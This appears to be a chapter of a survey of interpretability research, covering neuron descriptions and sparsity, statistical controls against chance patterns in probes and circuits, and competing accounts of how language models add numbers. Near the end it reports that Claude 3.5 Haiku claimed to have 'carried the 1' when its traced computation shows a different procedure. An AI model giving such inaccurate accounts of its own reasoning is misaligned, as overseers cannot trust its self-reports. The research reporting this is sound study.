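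Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this approach to answer three objections to studying neurons. They interpret each neuron's fixed output vector with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state in one layer affects the model's output. Averaging these estimates over many positions in text gives one matrix per layer, which can be used to identify the concepts a direction promotes.

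The first objection is that neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and a different one in another, for instance when its activation changes sign. Some of the consistency is also inevitable because the architecture keeps a neuron's output vector fixed, though it doesn't guarantee that the vector will correspond to a single recognisable concept.

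Another objection is that the model might represent the same concept differently in each layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The last objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher who wants to remove a fact from a model therefore still has to change many neurons, but can tell what most of them represent.

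Any errors in the J-lens carry over to these results. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that some text positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average, and presents an improved version that mostly discards these estimates.

Neurons also do reasonably well on the kind of practical task where learned features had given disappointing results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and outputs. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. Comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model also helped find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

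That comparison works because both models start from the same weights. Neurons transfer much less well between models trained separately. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that only 1–5% of neurons in GPT-2 models with different random seeds had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. Neurons therefore vary with the model's seed, much as learned features vary with the autoencoder's.

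### How many neurons a token needs

Even if every neuron had a perfect description, an explanation that involved all of them would be too long to follow, so Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons the model could do without. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. In every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9%.

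Tigges and colleagues did this in just one model, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that their figure omits part of that model. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it intact. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of the neurons in use. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%, which is still small.

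inneratom-ai then turned the test round, by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and asking how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, it went from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number that the model needed for each token rose:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
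|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both sides can find support in these results. The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so larger models are relatively sparser. But someone tracing how the largest Gemma model processes one token would have to consider about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest.

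These counts probably overstate how many neurons an ideal explanation would need. The test keeps the strongest activations, which aren't always the most important, and a better selection might preserve the predictions with fewer neurons. It also sets the other activations to zero, but for neurons that are always slightly active, using their average values would do less damage. A 2.9% rise in loss is also a stricter limit for a large model, because its loss is lower to begin with. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons than the full prediction does, as with Arora and colleagues' 100 neurons for choosing a verb. However, Bushnaq's warning that a small rise in loss can undo a lot of training applies to neurons as well as autoencoders.

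The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

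### From the parts to the mechanism

The 2026 work gives fairly good evidence that short descriptions fit most neurons. The separate claim that only a few neurons matter at a time looks weaker for larger models. Accurate descriptions of individual neurons are also little evidence that anyone understands how the neurons work together. For example, according to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, two research groups correctly described individual neurons in the permutation networks but still proposed conflicting algorithms.

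This helps to explain why experts reacted so differently to Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the most capable models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible if Hilton's is about mechanisms and Cammarata's is about what activates a single neuron.

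*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. The measurements that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published the following month answer part of the complaint that the essay was a hunch, but his complaint about the underlying problems still holds for interactions. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

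A large model with 286,000 neurons has about 41 billion pairs of neurons. Most pairs presumably have no important connection, but an explanation of the model has to identify the ones that do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the modular addition network with formulas, and the loss rose by 3%. Tigges and colleagues also put simulated values back into a network, but their 73% is for repairing the damage from ablating one neuron. That is a much weaker result, because errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

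Neurons are also only part of the mechanism, since only attention heads move information between tokens. In their circuit for names, Wang and colleagues described the heads in detail but did not explain the MLP blocks, where the neurons are.

Arora and colleagues come closest to explaining an interaction between neurons in a language model. A model can name the capital of the state that contains a given city by first finding the state and then its capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons for these steps, including a set that maps the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by intervening on them. The state is a plausible discrete variable whose location in the model is known. But the two steps are apparent from the question, so the researchers knew in advance which variable to look for.

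## Telling a mechanism from a chance pattern

Arora and colleagues knew which variable they were looking for. Researchers who don't know have to search, often through tens of thousands of neurons or every direction in a hidden state, and then report whatever fits best. A search that wide can turn up a convincing pattern where there is no mechanism, and this becomes more likely as models gain dimensions.

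### Separating points with a plane

A linear probe takes a hidden state of d numbers, h₁ to h_d, and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe outputs "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. Training adjusts the weights w and b to fit the labels. The points with a score of zero form a flat surface, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The probe classifies every training example correctly if all the "yes" examples lie on one side of this surface and all the "no" examples on the other.

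A straight line can sometimes separate two groups of points even when their labels mean nothing. Suppose we draw points on a sheet of paper, with no three on one line, and label each by tossing a coin. With three points, a straight line can separate the two groups in all eight possible labellings. With four points, a line can separate them in 14 of the 16 labellings, and with six points, in 32 of the 64.

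Thomas Cover published the general formula in 1965, and Orhan (2014) derives it in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no flat surface passes through more than d of them. The share of labellings of N points that a linear probe can fit perfectly then equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For N = d + 1 there are only d tosses, so the share is 100%. For N = 2(d + 1) there are 2d + 1 tosses, so either at most d are heads or at most d are tails, but never both. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the share is one half.

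A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, and half of all possible labellings of 8,194. The share falls steeply around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. A researcher with 4,000 sentences could find a direction that perfectly separates the sentences about animals from the rest, but could also find one that separates the sentences with even line numbers in the file. With 16,384 dimensions, the halfway point rises to 32,770 examples. Real hidden states tend to cluster, so the exact numbers will differ, but a perfect fit to the training examples does not show that the model represents the property being probed.

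Testing a probe on new examples shows whether it has only fitted a chance pattern, because a probe trained on random binary labels is right about half the time on examples it hasn't seen. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three models that process images and text. No probe got more than 53% of the held-out examples right in any layer, whereas probes for whether the model had really seen the image reached at least 99%. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task for 13 language models. Average accuracy was 33%, compared with 69% to 91% with the real labels.

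### The best of many

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues, who named their paper after the salmon, explain that the analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

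Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. Suppose none of them is related to whether a film review is positive, and a researcher tests each one on 300 reviews at the usual 5% significance level. About 1,840 neurons will pass by chance. If the neurons vary independently, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.24 with the label. Someone who saw only that neuron would calculate that chance produces such a correlation about once in 37,000 tests, without knowing that the researcher had run about that many.

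The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which in this example raises the required correlation to about 0.27. Researchers can also choose the neuron using one set of reviews and measure it on another. Neither method is standard yet for circuits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for handling thousands of such tests among the contributions statisticians could still make to the field.

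Ablation experiments are less prone to chance patterns because a network normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, so the measured effect is exact for that prompt. But a neuron chosen because it had the largest effect on one prompt will probably have a smaller effect on the next, so the effect to report is the one measured on prompts that weren't used to choose the neuron.

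### Labels that a probe can only memorise

New examples are a weaker safeguard when they contain the same words as the old ones. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this with ELMo, a recurrent language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word, but this also raises its accuracy on the test sentences, because most of their words appear in the training sentences too.

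| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the meaningless one. The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely better than the linear one at the real task and far better at the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may therefore have done better on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

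Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using the control task. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word only one label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning what words mean is largely memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because its own probe scored 74.48% on them. The doubt seems justified, because a probe can look up a word's label only if the hidden state identifies the word.

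Pimentel and colleagues also made a more radical point. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, then the hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Whether a model "encodes" parts of speech is then a question with a guaranteed answer. They propose measuring instead how much the hidden state adds to the word alone:

gain = (uncertainty about the label given the word) − (uncertainty given the hidden state)

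They estimated this for BERT, an early transformer, in eleven languages. In English, BERT's hidden states reduced the uncertainty about parts of speech by 0.16 bits more than a standard set of fixed word vectors did, out of a total of 3.61 bits. In six languages the estimated gain was zero or negative. A true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates reflect imperfect probes.

A baseline that uses only the input is more useful when looking for an algorithm, because it helps show what the model has worked out beyond that input. Comparing the Othello probe with a board on which discs never change colour served the same purpose. A simple version is to train the same classifier on the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with short sequences of letters from the prompt, and also uses shuffled labels as a baseline.

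### Networks that have learned nothing

Another way to find out what a method produces by itself is to apply it to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 features per autoencoder. To score a description, they marked tokens in a text and had a language model judge from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

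In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a further control, where Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Random weights scramble a token's vector in the same way every time, so the autoencoder can still find a direction for "bank" or "Tuesday", and a feature that responds to one word is very easy to describe.

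A different measurement did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has three. Entropy increased with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, whose features still detected particular words in every layer.

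Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that training produced the learned features, not that the features are worthless. They also cite evidence on the other side: the scores did distinguish trained from random weights in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in chess-playing transformers after training. In their own experiments, the gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew, which suggests that the score is less informative for large ones. Descriptions of neurons need the same comparison with random weights, since a neuron that responds to one word would also pass an easy test.

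Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which just passes the usual 5% threshold. With 100 copies it is 0.0099.

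One test compares probes on a trained model with probes on 100 randomised copies of it. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer, but in no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference between the two was far too large to be chance. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but most of what the probes find is already in the embeddings.

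A layer that fails this test can still contain the information, but an untrained network would have passed it along too. Randomising a single block of layers instead of the whole network shows whether that block contributes anything, and comparing against a half-trained copy shows whether the pattern appeared late in training.

Some critics think better methods would be more useful than more statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the proposed improvements, such as weaker probes and random baselines, are already statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. Others would judge an explanation only by whether it is useful in practice. But a benchmark of usefulness also needs a baseline, or a method could score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from these statistical requirements, which seems right, since its purpose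 is to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

### Twelve neurons

A group of neurons can pass all of these tests and still not do what a researcher says it does. In Goodfire's *Lion King* demonstration, the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without the group of 18 neurons and 0.91 without 18 random ones. Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment, but notes that Goodfire's public account leaves out how Goodfire chose the group's size, exactly how it removed the neurons, and how smaller subsets behave. Yavuz's own groups of 12 neurons were small enough for every subset to be tested.

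In the capital-city experiment, Yavuz chose the 12 neurons for their effect when set to zero, and the evidence for them looked excellent. They passed the comparison with random neurons, and the effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The pattern was nearly the same when Yavuz reworded the questions. Setting the same neurons to zero cut the logit gap by 24% on ten new questions, compared with 27% on the original ones. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on every question, even when Yavuz swapped the two options.

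That last result is a warning sign, since a neuron that matters equally for France and Sweden is unlikely to encode the identity of either capital. Swapping in activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing, which supports this suspicion. A typical neuron in the group had an activation of about 2.5, which differed from its average on the other questions by only about 0.12. Testing new questions or comparing against random neurons could not have revealed the problem, because the effect was real and general but not about capitals.

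In the two-step experiment, Yavuz patched activations from the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?", into the full question, "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" Each of the three models answered about half of the 20 questions correctly and clearly enough to be used. The table shows the median drop in the gap between the logits of the final answer and the intermediate one. A drop of 100% closes the gap, and a larger drop gives "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".

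| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Shifted by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Shifted by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed, by question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each sufficed | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Drop in the gap, the group's own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
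| Drop when patched from an unrelated two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Drop when the group is used on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

These neurons, unlike the capital-city group, are specific to their question. Patching the same group worked on rewordings of that question but had little effect on other questions, even with activations from the matching first step. In the control, activations from an unrelated question still produced roughly half of the full effect, although they contained nothing about Simba. Part of the shift therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, which lets the next most likely answer replace it. The models were already prone to this mistake and typically gave the intermediate answer on questions they got wrong, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. But patching raised the logit of the intermediate answer by about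 4.1 as well as lowering that of the final answer by about 3.7, so disruption probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The boundary around "these 12 neurons" is arbitrary, because fewer were often enough to shift the answer. Of the 28 questions where the whole group shifted it, four neurons or fewer were enough in 21, and a single neuron was enough in eight. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models.

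Simple arithmetic could produce many of the separate subsets, so they may not be backup mechanisms like the rival circuits in GPT-2. Suppose each of the 12 neurons moves the gap by 0.5. If the original gap is 2.8, any six neurons will close it, and so will the other six. If the gap is 3.3, it takes seven, and two groups of seven can't fit into 12 without sharing a neuron. Only the model's confidence differs between the two cases. Yavuz's data fit this explanation reasonably well. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a gap below 4, but for only four of the 13 with a larger gap. A subset's effect was also roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

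Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of real redundancy. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A alone reproduces every output when B is fixed at 0, and B alone does the same when A is fixed at 0. The two single-unit circuits are equally faithful and equally small, so neither criterion can distinguish them. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit that contains only B outputs 0. Only a circuit with both units matches the network under every such intervention. In a large model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

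Yavuz's study is small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and interventions only at the last token of the prompt. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because Yavuz picked the 12 neurons from thousands for their effect on the answer, then compared them with 12 random ones. A fairer control would repeat the whole selection for an arbitrary target, for example by searching for 12 neurons that make the model answer the riddle with "Denmark". Drori ran a control of this kind by searching for a circuit for a nonsense task, and found one, though it was larger.

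### Matching the control to the claim

Each control rules out one particular way of being wrong, so the ones a study needs depend on what it claims:

| Claim | What else could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden states contain a variable | The probe memorised examples or words, or the input already gave it away | New examples with new words; the same probe on the text and on random weights |
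| A neuron or learned feature stands for a concept | It responds to a single word | The same descriptions and scores on random weights; texts that express the concept in other words |
| This component matters most | It is the luckiest of thousands | A fresh set of prompts; a correction for the number of tests |
| These neurons carry a particular piece of information | Removing them disrupts the model in general | Activations from inputs where that information differs, and from inputs where it is the same |
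| These neurons are the mechanism | Other neurons would do as well | Subsets of the group; a second search that excludes it; the same search for an arbitrary target |

The claims get stronger from top to bottom, and a study making a later claim usually relies on an earlier one too. Goodfire's comparison with random neurons supports the claim that the group of 18 matters for the riddle. Claiming that the group carries the fact that Scar is the killer would also require activations from other riddles, including some with the same answer.

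Most of these controls take little compute, even for large models. Shuffling labels only requires retraining the probe, and Méloux and colleagues point out that randomising one block of layers doesn't require retraining the model. Testing every subset of a group of neurons is the exception. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, Goodfire's 18 have 262,144, and the roughly 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing a verb have about 10^30, so researchers can test only a sample of the subsets in a group that large.

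## Ordinary addition in large language models

Addition is a good test of whether models trained on general text learn discrete algorithms, because schoolchildren learn one that always works. It handles one column at a time, starting from the right:

digit = (a + b + incoming carry) mod 10

outgoing carry = 1 if a + b + incoming carry is at least 10, otherwise 0

For 36 + 59, the units sum to 15, so the answer ends in 5 and the 1 is carried to the tens, where 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, giving 95. The same procedure works for numbers of any length.

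Mueller and colleagues found little evidence of this carry in language models. Sutter and colleagues obtained a more promising result in Llama-3.1 8B, but it was probably spurious. One possible reason is that the model doesn't receive numbers as columns of digits. Its tokenizer turns every whole number from 0 to 999 into a single token, so the model receives 36 as one vector and produces 95 in one prediction. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how it computes the sum.

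### Thousands of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J 6B respond to prompts that add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers. In Llama 3 8B, activation patching showed that the first MLP block processes the numbers, a few attention heads copy them to the final token, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

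They then ranked the neurons in those later blocks by their effect on the answer. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Some directly raised the logits of the answers that fit their pattern. An automatic method matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern.

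Suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron promotes the numbers from 88 to 99, another promotes odd numbers and a third promotes multiples of 5. No single neuron determines the answer, but 95 is the only number that all three promote. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a term that Lin and colleagues also used for the narrow rules in Othello-GPT.

Ablations support this account. Removing every neuron with a given pattern reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and reduced it less on other prompts. When the researchers instead chose neurons for each prompt whose patterns fit it, removing 25 per layer brought accuracy in Pythia-6.9B close to zero. This was true at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

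Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of heuristics. But those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer, and some neurons failed to respond to numbers that fitted their pattern.

These results show that much of the models' arithmetic depends on neurons with narrow patterns. They are weaker evidence that the patterns are unrelated. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of pattern by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people who do this may impose their own categories. A set of rules can also look like a random collection if nobody has looked for what generates it.

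### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1 8B 98.0%. They approximated the hidden state of a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry is a straight line and each cosine and sine pair is a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

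They propose that the models add by a version of the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. Each number becomes an angle on every circle, and the model adds the angles:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
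| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

No step involves a carry, because the circle with period 100 handles both digits at once. As in modular addition, the other circles help separate close answers. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but 36 degrees on the one with period 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J by patching. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's hidden state with the fitted helix's value for the original number. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 6.13 for a standard compression to nine dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices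 for both numbers to the final token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two helices using the usual trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this central step. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which probably uses other methods as well.

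The account does help explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries probably don't explain the low answers, since answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units called for a carry. The circles suggest a better explanation, because an answer that is off by 10 matches the correct one on three of the four circles. If the circle with period T contributes cos(2π(c − 95)/T) to the score of an answer c, then the correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 85 and 105 score 3.81 and 94 scores only 1.12. GPT-J's logits did rise and fall with a period of 10.

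Different models seem to learn similar wave-like representations of numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports them in six models from three families. This is stronger evidence about how models store numbers than about how they add them.

### Tracing one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third account concerns a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model reaches its answer to one prompt:

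1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP blocks. Each of its learned features takes its input from the hidden state in one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt and substitute the features for the MLP blocks. Wherever the imitation is inaccurate, add an error node that supplies the difference, so that the output exactly matches the model's.
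3. Fix the attention weights and layer normalisation at their values on this prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. Draw an arrow from each node to the later ones it affects. Its strength is the first node's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

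*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the graph for 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for "about 36 plus about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92". Another path computes the last digit, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". The paths then combine to give 95.

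This also makes a carry unnecessary. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, and 92 is close enough. An estimate off by more than five would give an answer wrong by 10, the same kind of mistake GPT-J makes.

Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, while the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given a last digit of 2, as in 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph is therefore a better guide to which part of the answer will change than to what the new digit will be.

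The last-digit path needs a lookup step because of how features work. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. Let u(a) and v(b) be the contributions of the two numbers, measured so that the feature is active when u(a) + v(b) > 0. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. No feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Features for particular pairs of digits have to come first, like entries in an addition table.

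The model uses these entries for more than written sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The lookup is therefore a reusable step, since memorised sums would not explain this change.

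When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for the answer did not show this procedure. It showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for these examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

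Some of the loss has been measured. The features for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the features for a smaller, 18-layer model without error nodes, and the top prediction matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. In one graph they present as representative of that model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes, which are unexplained. A more lenient measure, which counts each step separately, gives 80%.

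The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. If a text repeats the name "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not the matching an induction head used to find it. This is less of a problem for short sums, since the heads mostly copy the two numbers and the MLP blocks do the rest of the computation.

### One computation or three?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same behavior in different terms. For example, a neuron might be active when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for a remainder of 5 after division by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds to one angle on the circle with period 10. In an attribution graph, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" would have the same function.

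Ameisen and colleagues consider the other two accounts compatible with their own. They found similar heuristics, but also connections between them, and suggest "graph of heuristics" as a better name. A few features don't fit the helix, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Based on a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits for individual digits. For example, a neuron for results between 200 and 290 would help with the higher digits.

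Researchers still disagree about whether the rules are unrelated or belong to one procedure. The best evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1 8B on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle, which would suit addition modulo 12.

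They showed this by patching between tasks. Copying the relevant part of the hidden state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly. Copying from a question about months into a sum produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The result also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The sum is therefore a variable that the model computes and uses in several tasks.

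Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's combined output points to the sum's angle on the corresponding circle. Without the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the correct sum. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input from each number and multiply them, as the trigonometric identities require. The inputs were more mixed for plain sums, so these results only partly fill the gap in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account.

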